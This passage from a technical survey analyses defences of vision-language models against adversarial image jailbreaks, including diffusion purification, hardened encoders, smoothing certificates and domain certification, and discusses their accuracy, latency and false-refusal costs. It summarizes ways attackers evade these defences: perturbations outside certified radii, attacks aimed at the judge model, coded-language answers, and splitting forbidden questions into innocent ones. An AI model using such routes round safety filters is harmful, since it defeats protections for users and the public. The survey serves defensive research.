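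Text suffers most because its meaning depends on very small details. A dog covers thousands of pixels and is still recognizable when blurred, but the strokes on a distant sign may be only one or two pixels wide, and a few pixels separate a 3 from an 8. Once noise has hidden these details, the diffusion model fills in plausible ones, which may form the wrong character. Fu and colleagues likewise attribute the loss to purification smoothing over or distorting fine detail.

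The diffusion model of Wang and colleagues requires images of 256 by 256 pixels, but LLaVA-1.5's usual encoder takes images of 336 by 336. Shrinking an image from the larger size to the smaller can add to the damage, because it leaves 58% as many pixels and enlarging the image again does not restore the lost detail.

Shrinking images before purifying them could make a purifier useless for documents. If a printed page has 50 lines and the purifier shrinks it to a height of 256 pixels, each line gets about five pixels, including the space between lines, which is too few to read even before the purifier adds noise. An operator could cut the page into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and purify each one at full resolution, but a screenshot of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 16 tiles. Purifying them one after another at DiffPure's measured speed would take 37 seconds.

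Screenshots and charts have the same weakness, since they rely on small labels and thin lines. The errors could also be hard to notice, because the user sees the original image while the model answers from the purified one. If purification changes a digit on an invoice, a user who asks for the total gets no warning. Fu and colleagues did not test documents or charts, and LLaVA-1.5 already reads text in images poorly, so a newer model that people use for paperwork could lose more accuracy.

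### Tasks that purification barely affects

DiffCAP raised LLaVA's CIDEr score for captions on COCO by almost five points and OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 81.4. But on Flickr30k, both models did slightly worse with DiffCAP and much worse with DiffPure. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and captions depend mainly on the large objects in a picture, so a good score does not show that the purifier preserved small details.

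DiffCAP did no harm on POPE, a hallucination benchmark that asks whether particular objects, some of them absent, are in a picture. A larger LLaVA model scored between 82.7 and 85.0 on the benchmark's three parts without DiffCAP and between 83.2 and 86.3 with it. CLIP's accuracy at classifying CalTech101 pictures also hardly changed. It was 83.3% without a purifier, 83.6% with DiffPure and 82.6% with DiffCAP.

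An operator whose users mostly ask about photographs could therefore accept DiffCAP's effect on answers. But these results come from DiffCAP's settings for weak attacks. With the minimum noise it needs against stronger attacks, such as the 2023 jailbreaks, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean TextVQA images by about 12 points instead of 9.

### Noise and safety training

DiffPure-VLM combines purification with a model fine-tuned to tolerate noise, so any performance lost to the fine-tuning counts against the defense. Wang and colleagues used MM-Vet to measure the effect of fine-tuning. On this benchmark, GPT-4 grades answers about recognition, text, knowledge, spatial relations and mathematics. They compared their own training data with VLGuard, the earlier safety dataset. The noise in the table has a standard deviation of about 26 brightness steps.

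| Model | Original, clean | Original, noisy | Their tuning, clean | Their tuning, noisy | VLGuard tuning, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (8B) | 59.9 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 52.5 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 33.0 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 26.7 | 24.0 | 26.9 | 27.3 | 17.5 |

Noise alone lowered the overall scores of all three original models by 1.7 to 5.5 points. InternVL2, by far the best of them, lost the most. Its score on questions that involve reading text fell from 71.9 to 66.8, and its mathematics score from 65.4 to 53.5. MiniGPT-4's reading score rose from 13.5 to 16.9, but it was very low to begin with. LLaVA's loss was modest, which agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that adding noise left its performance on clean images largely intact.

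Fine-tuning by Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of InternVL2 and LLaVA on clean images by about three or four points but did not lower MiniGPT-4's. It made the models less sensitive to noise, but the tuned InternVL2 still scored lower on noisy images than the original did. InternVL2's score fell 7.4 points from the original model on clean images to the tuned model on noisy ones. This drop is the closest estimate here of how much performance users would lose with DiffPure-VLM. It may be too low for images containing text, because adding noise, unlike purification, does not change the resolution or replace details with invented ones.

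How much usefulness a model loses depends heavily on the training data. Training on VLGuard lowered InternVL2's score by 17 points (the paper prints 7.0, but the scores it reports differ by 17.0). Wang and colleagues kept more of the model's usefulness by including more than two general tasks for every safety example and having GPT-4V expand answers that were too short to learn from. When they raised the proportion of safety examples, the model gave fewer toxic answers, but its MM-Vet score fell.

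### Encoders trained on attacked images

Replacing the image encoder with a hardened one avoids purification. In Fu and colleagues' results, FARE trained at 2/255 preserved text better than either diffusion purifier, and FARE trained at 4/255 did about as well as DiffCAP. These encoders gave far less protection against attacks in the same experiments, but that comparison favors purification because the attacker did not know about the purifiers.

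Newer encoders offer a much better trade-off between robustness and performance on clean images. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP encoders, which other researchers had trained from scratch on attacked versions of an enormous number of web images and their captions. On clean TextVQA images, LLaVA scored 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 31.0% with FARE, 39.0% with an AdvXLCLIP encoder the same size as CLIP, and 42.3% with a larger one. On COCO captions, its scores with both AdvXLCLIP encoders were within about a point of the 121.3 it scored with CLIP.

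The larger encoder's extra capacity may hide some of the cost of hardening, so the four-point loss at equal size is the fairer figure. It is still much smaller than the 16 points LLaVA lost with DiffPure. Hardened encoders are far from immune to attack, and an operator has to train the VLM around the new encoder. But their robustness was measured using attacks that followed gradients through the whole defended model, which are more reliable than tests that left the purifier out. A service that mostly handles documents would do better to start with a hardened encoder than with DiffPure.

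### False refusals

Refusing a harmless request can be worse than giving a slightly wrong answer, but the usual accuracy benchmarks do not distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues attribute InternVL2's large drop on MM-Vet after VLGuard training to overdefensiveness. That is plausible, since the model also gave far fewer toxic answers, but refusals and mistakes lower an MM-Vet score in the same way. A proper test would ask the model harmless but sensitive questions, such as one about the dose on a medicine label, with and without the defense.

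Delattre and colleagues report how much accuracy their filter loses to smoothing. At their usual rate of text noise, accuracy was 94.0% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 91.0% with $\sigma = 1$ when the noise affected only the part of the prompt where an attacker might add tokens. When the noise could replace any token, accuracy fell to about 33%. Random words destroy a caption's meaning much faster than image noise destroys a picture, especially since a denoiser cleans the picture.

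These accuracies measure how often the filter misses harmful memes. They can't show how often it refuses harmless ones, because the test set contains only memes that LLaVA-Guard had already labeled unsafe. This is also why accuracy without noise is exactly 100%. The filter blocks an input if even one of 10,000 noisy copies is labeled unsafe, so it should miss very few of these memes. The reported accuracies are therefore probably based on a majority vote or on single noisy copies.

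The number of harmless requests the low threshold would block depends on how LLaVA-Guard's mistakes are spread across images. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 noisy copies of every photograph, the smoothed filter would block practically every photograph. If the mistakes were concentrated on a few unusual pictures, most users would never notice. Only a test on harmless inputs can show which case is closer to the truth.

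Voting on whether answers are harmful, as Seferis and colleagues propose, carries a milder risk. With 100 noisy copies and the usual failure probability of 0.001, at least 66 answers must be labeled "harmless" to confirm a majority. Requiring a certified radius of 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.5$ raises that minimum to 95. A question about recipes would pass easily, but one about poisons in a detective novel might not if the judge model labels one answer in ten harmful. The service will refuse more such questions as the operator requires a larger radius.

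Attackers can also cause false refusals on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that subtly altered images can make safety filters reject harmless requests.

### Waiting time and hardware

Fu and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per image for DiffPure and 1.1 seconds for DiffCAP. Almost all of that time goes into denoising. DiffCAP's additional checks take about 10 milliseconds for each step of added noise, far less than the time DiffCAP saves by adding less noise. Both purifiers need about 2.5 gigabytes of GPU memory. JPEG compression takes a hundredth of a second, and a hardened encoder adds no time because it replaces the old one.

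A wait of one or two seconds is noticeable but tolerable in a chat. Certification can take much longer. When Seferis and colleagues used four A100 GPUs to certify answers from LLaVA 1.6, another open model, it took about 2.8 seconds with 100 noisy copies and 38 seconds with 1,000.

With 10,000 noisy copies, Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per input on one H100 GPU to certify their filter against changes to both image and text. Certifying against image changes alone took 156 seconds. The proof's calculations take less than a second, and running LLaVA-Guard takes nearly all the rest. More efficient processing cut the time by about 30% without changing the certificate. A faster version took 44 seconds, but its average image radius was a quarter smaller and its average text budget was a sixth smaller.

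The next table, which is not from any of these papers, converts the measurements into the number of GPUs that a service with a million image requests a day would have to keep running around the clock. It does not account for peaks in demand or the computation ordinarily needed to answer the requests.

| Defense | GPU-seconds per request | GPUs for a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP | 1.1 | 13 |
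| DiffPure | 2.3 | 27 |
| Certified answer, 100 copies | 11 | 130 |
| Certified filter, cheaper version | 44 | 510 |
| Certified answer, 1,000 copies | 152 | 1,760 |
| Certified filter, full version | 500 | 5,800 |

The filter figures are for H100s and the others are for slower A100s, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figures also come from small open models, and a large commercial model would need more computation for each noisy copy.

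### A hundred or ten thousand model calls

If a service pays a tenth of a cent per answer, answering 100 copies costs 10 cents and answering 10,000 costs $10. That increase only about doubles the largest possible radius at $\sigma = 0.5$, from 0.75 to 1.60. Ten thousand copies would also take Seferis and colleagues' four GPUs more than six minutes, even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of copies. A live service can therefore realistically use only 100 copies or fewer.

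Batching, or processing many copies at once, removes much of the waiting. The GPU loads the model's weights from memory for each token of a reply, and it can use one load for many replies. Seferis and colleagues found that the time stayed almost constant, at about 1.6 seconds, up to roughly 50 copies. In principle, certification takes no longer than a normal answer if all the copies fit into one batch.

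Much of the saving from batching disappears on a busy service. Operators already fill their batches with requests from different users, as Seferis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so 50 copies of one request take up space that could have served 50 people. Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic for each copy or the memory each reply occupies, and the judge still has to label every reply. It also does little to shorten the wait for a single purified image, because each denoising step needs the result of the previous one.

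Chat services usually display a reply as the model writes it. If voting relies on a judge that labels complete answers, the user would also have to wait until the last copy is done and the vote is over before seeing the first word.

An operator can calculate certified radii in advance on a sample of images and prompts, without repeating the calculation for every user. The live service must still take the vote on every request, because the certificate applies to the smoothed system's decision. The number of copies needed for the vote depends on the threshold. A hundred may be enough for a clear majority, but the hybrid filter's threshold of one in 22,000 requires about 100,000 copies to catch borderline attacks reliably. At the speed of image-only smoothing, that would take an H100 about 26 minutes per request.

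### Defending only suspicious images

Defenders can reply that most uploads need no treatment. If a lightweight detector sent only 2% of ordinary images to DiffPure, the average delay would fall from 2.3 seconds to about 0.05, plus the detector's running time, and the average loss on TextVQA would fall from 16 points to about 0.3. A 38-second certification would add less than a second on average.

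These savings require a detector that is fast and seldom wrong. JailGuard loses much of the saving because it runs the VLM several times for every upload. Wang and colleagues describe another detector, CIDER, as efficient but say it noticeably reduces the model's helpfulness.

Selective purification also makes attacks easier. An image that the detector does not flag goes to the model unpurified, so an attacker can evade the detector instead of finding a perturbation that survives purification. Exempting documents, which purification degrades most, would let an attacker bypass purification by adding a perturbation to a scanned page.

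Certification can lose its guarantee when a detector decides which images go to the vote. Suppose a clean image passes the detector and goes directly to the VLM. An attacker alters it slightly, within the certified radius, and the altered version also passes. The vote never takes place, so its certificate does not apply. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to prove that every harmful alteration within the radius triggers the detector.

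Smoothing the detector would certify that its decision stays the same under small changes to an image. If it passes a clean image, it must also pass every altered version within the certified radius, so the certificate would not prove that the detector catches small adversarial changes.

The guarantee still holds if the decision to take a vote depends on something the image cannot influence. For example, an operator could take a vote whenever the text of the prompt looks harmful, regardless of the image. Each certificate from Seferis and colleagues already assumes a fixed prompt, so changing the pixels could not switch off the vote. Most users would never encounter the delay. But requests whose text looks harmless would get no protection, including those that become harmful only when combined with the image. An attacker could also try to reword a harmful prompt until it no longer triggers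 the vote.

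## What a certificate leaves unproved

A service that can afford thousands of noisy copies gets a proof about a vote. Its operator wants to know whether an attacker can get harmful help from the model. To conclude from the proof that no attacker can, the operator has to assume that:

- the attacker's image lies within the certified radius,
- the attacker started from an image that the operator has certified,
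- the prompt is the one in the certificate,
- the user receives what the vote decided, and
- a single answer shows whether the model has helped with something harmful.

An image classifier meets the last three conditions automatically because it has no prompt and its label is its entire output, but a chat model can fail any of the five.

### The size of the change

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 noisy copies, no certified radius exceeds 1.60, while the smallest budget in the 2023 jailbreak experiments, 16/255 per value, allows an l2 norm of about 24 on a 224-by-224 image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that certificates do not yet make models secure, show how to convert one kind of budget into the other. If an image has $d$ values and a certified l2 radius of $R$, the certificate covers every attack that changes each value by less than

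$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a radius of 1.60 and 150,528 values, the limit is 0.0041, or about one brightness step, compared with the attack's 16.

An attacker who alters fewer values can change each of them more. Within a radius of 1.60, about 650 of the 150,528 values can each change by 16 steps. But turning a single pixel from white to black changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, which gives an l2 norm of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. This exceeds the radius, so the certificate does not cover adding even a full stop to a white page. Harmful text drawn in an image, which Jain and colleagues list among the ways to exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions, is much further outside the radius, as is almost any newly made image.

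More computation cannot realistically close the gap. At $\sigma = 0.5$, certifying a radius of 24 would take more than $10^{500}$ noisy copies. Certifying it with 10,000 copies would require noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 7.6, more than seven times the difference between black and white. Averaging the picture over blocks of 56 by 56 pixels would still leave noise of about 0.14, so a denoiser could recover little more than the rough colors of 16 large squares.

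Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, so a better certificate needs other facts about the model. Delattre and colleagues suggest using a known limit on how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes.

An attack outside the radius may still fail, as many did against LLaVA with a smoothed encoder, but only tests support that protection.

### The starting image

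Someone who wants a classifier to misread a stop sign has to start from a stop sign and limit the change, because a picture that has turned into something else should get a different label. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, points out that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier. A distance limit is a rough way of requiring that the picture still shows the same thing.

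An attacker attempting a jailbreak has no reason to stay close to any particular image, because a model should not explain how to commit a crime no matter what picture comes with the request. Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful distance limit exists for jailbreaks.

Seferis and colleagues reply that once a model has refused a harmful request, it should keep refusing however the attacker alters the image. That is the right goal, but a certificate proves that the model keeps refusing only for images in a small ball around the one the operator tested. Judging by volume, it would take more than $10^{266{,}000}$ certificates to cover all possible 224-by-224 images with balls of radius 1.60.

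The reply does suffice when the attacker cannot choose the image. A shopping app might let customers ask questions only about its own product photographs, which the operator can certify in advance. Or a user might ask a harmless question about a photograph that somebody else tampered with before it reached the model. In both cases a genuine original exists, and the certificate works as it does for a classifier if the tampering stays within the certified radius.

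Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a system can compute the certificate around the image it receives, so the operator does not need a copy of the original image. If the attacker moved the image by less than the certified radius, the original lies within that radius and has the same verdict. The system can refuse whenever it cannot certify the received image.

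This argument still requires an original image nearby. Cullen and colleagues stress that an attacked image can have a valid certificate, because the radius only shows how far away the nearest different verdict might be. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label with 75% probability for every image. It can certify any image, including those it labels wrongly. Similarly, if an attacker makes an image from scratch that leads the VLM to write harmful answers and the judge misses them, the system can certify the "harmless" verdict for that image.

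Certifying a large sample of images gives a broader guarantee, but only against an attacker who has to alter whichever image comes next from the same source. For this kind of attacker, Mangal and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the share of images that a model classifies correctly and certifiably is a lower bound on its accuracy after any attack within the budget. If an operator can certify a harmless verdict for 95% of ordinary photographs, an attacker who alters a random photograph within the budget can overturn the verdict at most 5% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover a jailbreaker who can try many photographs and keep one from the other 5%.

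Certificates can even help an attacker search for a successful attack. An attacker who can see the certified radii knows which regions contain no successful attack and can look elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### A different prompt

A reworded request needs a new certificate, and rewording takes no technical skill. Even the joint certificate of Delattre and colleagues covers only a few added tokens.

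If the text of a request is plainly dangerous, a filter that checks only the text gives a much stronger guarantee than image smoothing, because no change to the image can affect its decision. Smoothing is therefore most useful for requests that look harmless without the image, which are also the requests where the attacker's choice of image matters most.

Attempts to certify text-only models against jailbreak prompts tend to replace the missing distance limit with an assumption about attacks. The SmoothLLM defense makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the replies. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a certificate for SmoothLLM against attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. The certificate assumes that an attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of the string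 have changed, whereas the original analysis assumed that it never works after such changes.

To find realistic values, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* fits a curve to the measured success rate of an attack after $i$ characters have changed:

$$\text{ASR}(i) = a e^{-bi} + c.$$

The rest of the guarantee is calculated from the majority vote. If each altered copy defeats the attack 80% of the time, a majority of 11 copies defeats it 98.8% of the time. But a new attack might tolerate changed characters better than the attacks used to produce the curve. If each copy defeated it only 40% of the time, the majority would defeat it only 25% of the time. This kind of guarantee is more realistic than the original one, but unlike the smoothing theorem for images, it depends on future attacks behaving like known ones.

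A certificate can also cover a collection of prompts. *Lumos* (2025) does this for two small open text models. For each of ten prompts, it samples 50 jailbreaks at random and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe answer. The bounds average 39% and 90% for Llama 3.2 (3B), and 52% and 76% for Qwen3 (4B). On three of the ten prompts, the upper bound for Qwen3 is 21%, so the certificate shows that the model is unsafe on them.

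The reassuring results are less useful because the bounds apply to a jailbreak drawn at random from the collection. If one jailbreak in 100 always works and the others never do, the probability of a safe answer is 99%, but an attacker will use the one that works.

### What the user receives

The vote of Seferis and colleagues produces a verdict, but the user needs a text response. Some ways of choosing that response void the guarantee.

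After a "harmless" verdict, the most natural choice for the service is to return the VLM's answer for the uploaded image, without noise. This is also the worst choice, because optimized perturbations are fragile. An attack may work on the exact pixels uploaded but fail on nearly every noisy copy. The vote would then correctly return "harmless", and the user would receive the harmful answer.

Returning the answer to one of the noisy copies is better, because the smoothing theorem limits how many of these answers can be harmful. If 99% are harmless on the original image and $\sigma$ is 0.5, at most about 9% can be harmful at a distance of 0.5 from it, and at most half at the edge of the certified radius. The majority verdict is still "harmless" everywhere inside the radius, but an attacker needs only one harmful answer. At a distance of 0.5, an attacker who tries ten times with fresh noise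 could have a 62% chance of getting at least one.

The service can reduce this risk by checking the chosen answer with the judge and refusing if the judge flags it. The table shows the largest possible chance that a user receives a harmful answer, assuming the judge misses 5% of the harmful answers to noisy copies of the original image. These figures are calculated from the smoothing theorem, not measured.

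| What the service sends | Original image | Distance 0.5 | Ten tries at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to a noisy copy, unchecked | 1% | 9.2% | 62% |
| The answer only if the judge passes it, with the judge still missing 5% | 0.05% | 0.46% | 4.5% |
| The answer only if the judge passes it, with the attack also aimed at the judge | 0.05% | 1.1% | 10.5% |

The last row allows for an attack that steers the VLM toward harmful answers that the judge tends to miss. On the original image, the probability that an answer is both harmful and missed is 1% times 5%, or 0.05%. The theorem also applies to this combined event, so its probability at a distance of 0.5 is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.0005) + 1)$, or 1.1%.

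Checking the answer that the user will receive matters more than taking a large vote on every request. Each request needs only one noisy copy and one judged answer. The operator needs thousands of copies only to establish the original 1% and 0.05%, which it can do in advance for images it knows. If the attacker supplies an image far from all of those, the limits in the table no longer apply and the judge is the only remaining defense.

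An operator can avoid sending generated text when the model should refuse by having the service vote on whether the VLM refuses, rather than on whether its answers are harmful. If most noisy copies lead to a refusal, the service sends a fixed message. Within the certified radius, the attacker gets that message every time, apart from rare errors in the vote. This works only for requests that the model refuses on its own, and users whose requests pass the vote still receive a generated answer.

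Rare failures remain a problem even without an attack on the image. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a text model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Its guarantee doesn't involve a distance between inputs, because the prompt stays the same. The usual method is to sample many answers and compute a confidence interval. In one of the paper's examples, sampling found no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher setting.

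Even if none of a model's 10,000 answers is harmful, the upper limit of a 99% confidence interval for its rate of harmful answers is 0.053%. At that rate, someone who asked 2,000 times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Nazeri and colleagues search for the rare failures directly. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token and steer the search toward branches where the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. They then add up the model's probabilities for the harmful answers they find, which gives a lower bound on the total risk that is valid even if the steering is poor. This bound can prove that a model is dangerous on some prompt, but a bound near zero may only mean that the search missed harmful answers.

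### Harm that one answer does not show

Some harmful answers look harmless when read without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attacks in which a text model answered in coded language, which a classifier that read only the answer did not flag. After they replaced it with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation, human testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query.

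The judge in a smoothing certificate can also read the prompt without invalidating the proof, because the prompt is fixed. It cannot examine the uploaded image, because the proof requires every decision to depend only on the noisy copy. Otherwise, an attacker could influence the verdict through the original image, which the noise does not protect. This is a problem when the judge needs to know what the picture shows. If a user photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, "Yes, fry it in butter" is good advice for one mushroom and deadly for another. The judge has to tell them apart from the noisy copy, and heavy noise may hide the details that distinguish them.

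Harm can also depend on what comes later in the same answer. Nazeri and colleagues assume in their search that once part of an answer is harmful, no continuation can make it harmless. This is reasonable for working instructions for a crime, but less so for a fraudulent message that the model quotes in order to warn people about it. A long, ordinary answer can also turn dangerous in its last paragraph, so a vote on the opening words is not enough. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* develops separate certificates for single tokens, longer sequences, phrases and conversations with several turns, since a guarantee for one does not automatically extend to the next.

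Smoothing is especially hard to apply to conversations. The model's first reply becomes part of the input for its second, so a certificate for the second reply holds only for that particular first reply. An operator could instead run the entire conversation separately for each noisy copy and have the judge label the whole transcript. But the user's later messages would have to follow a script, while a real attacker reads each reply before deciding what to ask next. Risk also accumulates over a conversation. If each of ten replies has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful can be as high as 10%.

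A harmful project is hardest for any judge to detect when it is made up of harmless questions. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had one language model split forbidden questions into innocent-looking ones, put them to a more knowledgeable model and combine the answers. They measured success by how much the first model's confidence in the correct answer to the forbidden question rose. On average, this method revealed more than a standard jailbreak did, and safety filters flagged it less often. The difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons.

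Someone could gather forbidden information over a series of questions without jailbreaking the model, even if every reply had a valid "harmless" certificate and a correct label from the judge. Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the total amount of forbidden information that someone can gain this way. They also prove that any defense that enforces such a limit makes the model less useful, since honest users need many of the same facts.

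### Bounds that hold for every prompt

A certificate need not depend on a particular image or a distance. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit the probability that a text model gives a particular unwanted answer, whatever the prompt. They designed the method for specialized services, such as a medical chatbot that should not help with tax fraud.

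Their system, VALID, pairs a capable general model $L$ with a small guide model $G$, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide assigns a probability to an answer without seeing the user's prompt. VALID then works as follows:

1. The general model writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the answer.
2. VALID compares the probability that each model gives to this answer. It sends the answer to the user if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, where $k$ is a threshold that the operator chooses.
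3. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again, up to $T$ times in total.
4. If it has rejected every attempt, it declines to answer.

The probability that a user receives the answer $y$ is then at most

$$2^{kN}\, T\, G(y).$$

In each attempt, the general model generates $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and VALID accepts it only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability that VALID returns $y$ is therefore at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$. This bound does not depend on the prompt $x$, so no prompt can raise the probability above it.

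For example, with a threshold of $k = 5$, one attempt and a 20-token answer, the bound is $2^{-60}$, or about $10^{-18}$, if the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1 in 256. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1 in 16, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict that answer.

In the medical test, the general model was Llama 3 (8B) and the guide had 184 million parameters. When Emde and colleagues required every off-topic answer in their test set to have a bound of at most $10^{-5}$, VALID wrongly rejected 15% of genuine medical answers, and the score on a medical question benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of $10^{-10}$, the score fell to 47.7%. A service that handles ten requests a second and tolerates a given off-topic answer about once a year needs a bound of roughly $10^{-9}$, so it would lose a good deal of accuracy.

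This kind of guarantee avoids most of the gaps in smoothing. It needs no clean original or fixed prompt, and it applies to the text the user receives. Emde and colleagues tested only text models, but their proof makes no assumption about the general model's input. The same bound should therefore hold for a VLM given any image, including one with a harmful request written on it.

The main gap is that each bound covers only one exact answer. An answer with two interchangeable wordings in each of 40 places has about $10^{12}$ versions. If each version has a bound of $10^{-10}$, the bounds add up to about 100. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this total doesn't limit the chance of receiving one of those versions. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the sum over all forbidden answers. They instead use the largest bound among the answers in a finite test set, which leaves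 out any forbidden answer not in the set.

The guide also detects off-topic answers much better than harmful ones. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. Because the guide does not take the question as input, it might accept the same answer when someone asks how often to shower. They also expect the guide to fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they describe their method as silencing a model on unwanted subjects rather than aligning it. A guide for a medical chatbot could accept a dangerous dose recommendation because it is still a medical answer. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject, so a guide trained on everything the assistant may discuss would rule out very little.

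### Are small guarantees worth having?

Several researchers doubt that proofs about small perturbations improve security much. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater", in which operators who believe that a model is provably robust neglect other protections. They reply to the objection that even a limited guarantee is better than none by arguing that the word "guarantee" misleads people who do not know its conditions. The concern applies to the VLM experiments because a proof that covers changes of one brightness step per value is easy to mistake for a defense against the 2023 attack.

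Rando and colleagues are more sympathetic to the research than to its use as a security claim. Their group includes Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped develop the denoised smoothing that many later certificates use. The group considers robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for a secure classifier, and notes that it remains unsolved after a decade of work. They still value such precise problems because researchers can measure progress on them, which is much harder for jailbreaks in general. They ask authors to state whether a paper studies a real threat or a simplified problem.

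Mangal and colleagues make the best case for certificates. They call robustness to small changes a minimal requirement for models in security-critical settings, and argue that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing. A second model could estimate the similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once. Measuring changes by a simple distance leaves out many attacks, but it allows a proof that no future attack within a set distance can overturn. They add that methods for small distances have helped researchers certify models against other changes, such as rotations.

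The case for certification is weaker for current VLMs than for classifiers. Mangal and colleagues think certification is most useful when developers train the model for it, but the experiments on LLaVA and LLaVA-Guard certified existing models. Certification is also a minimal requirement, so it is informative mainly when a model fails. Seferis and colleagues found that LLaVA answered one prompt harmfully on most noisy copies, which revealed a weakness that the operator could fix. The operator learns much less from a successful certificate for another prompt.

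Defenses without proofs can cover a much wider range of attacks. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found any one jailbreak that got the final system of Cunningham and colleagues to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. An earlier version had also held up in the main testing program, but experts outside that program later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools. A proof would have ruled out such a break, but no existing certificate covers attackers who can write whatever they like.
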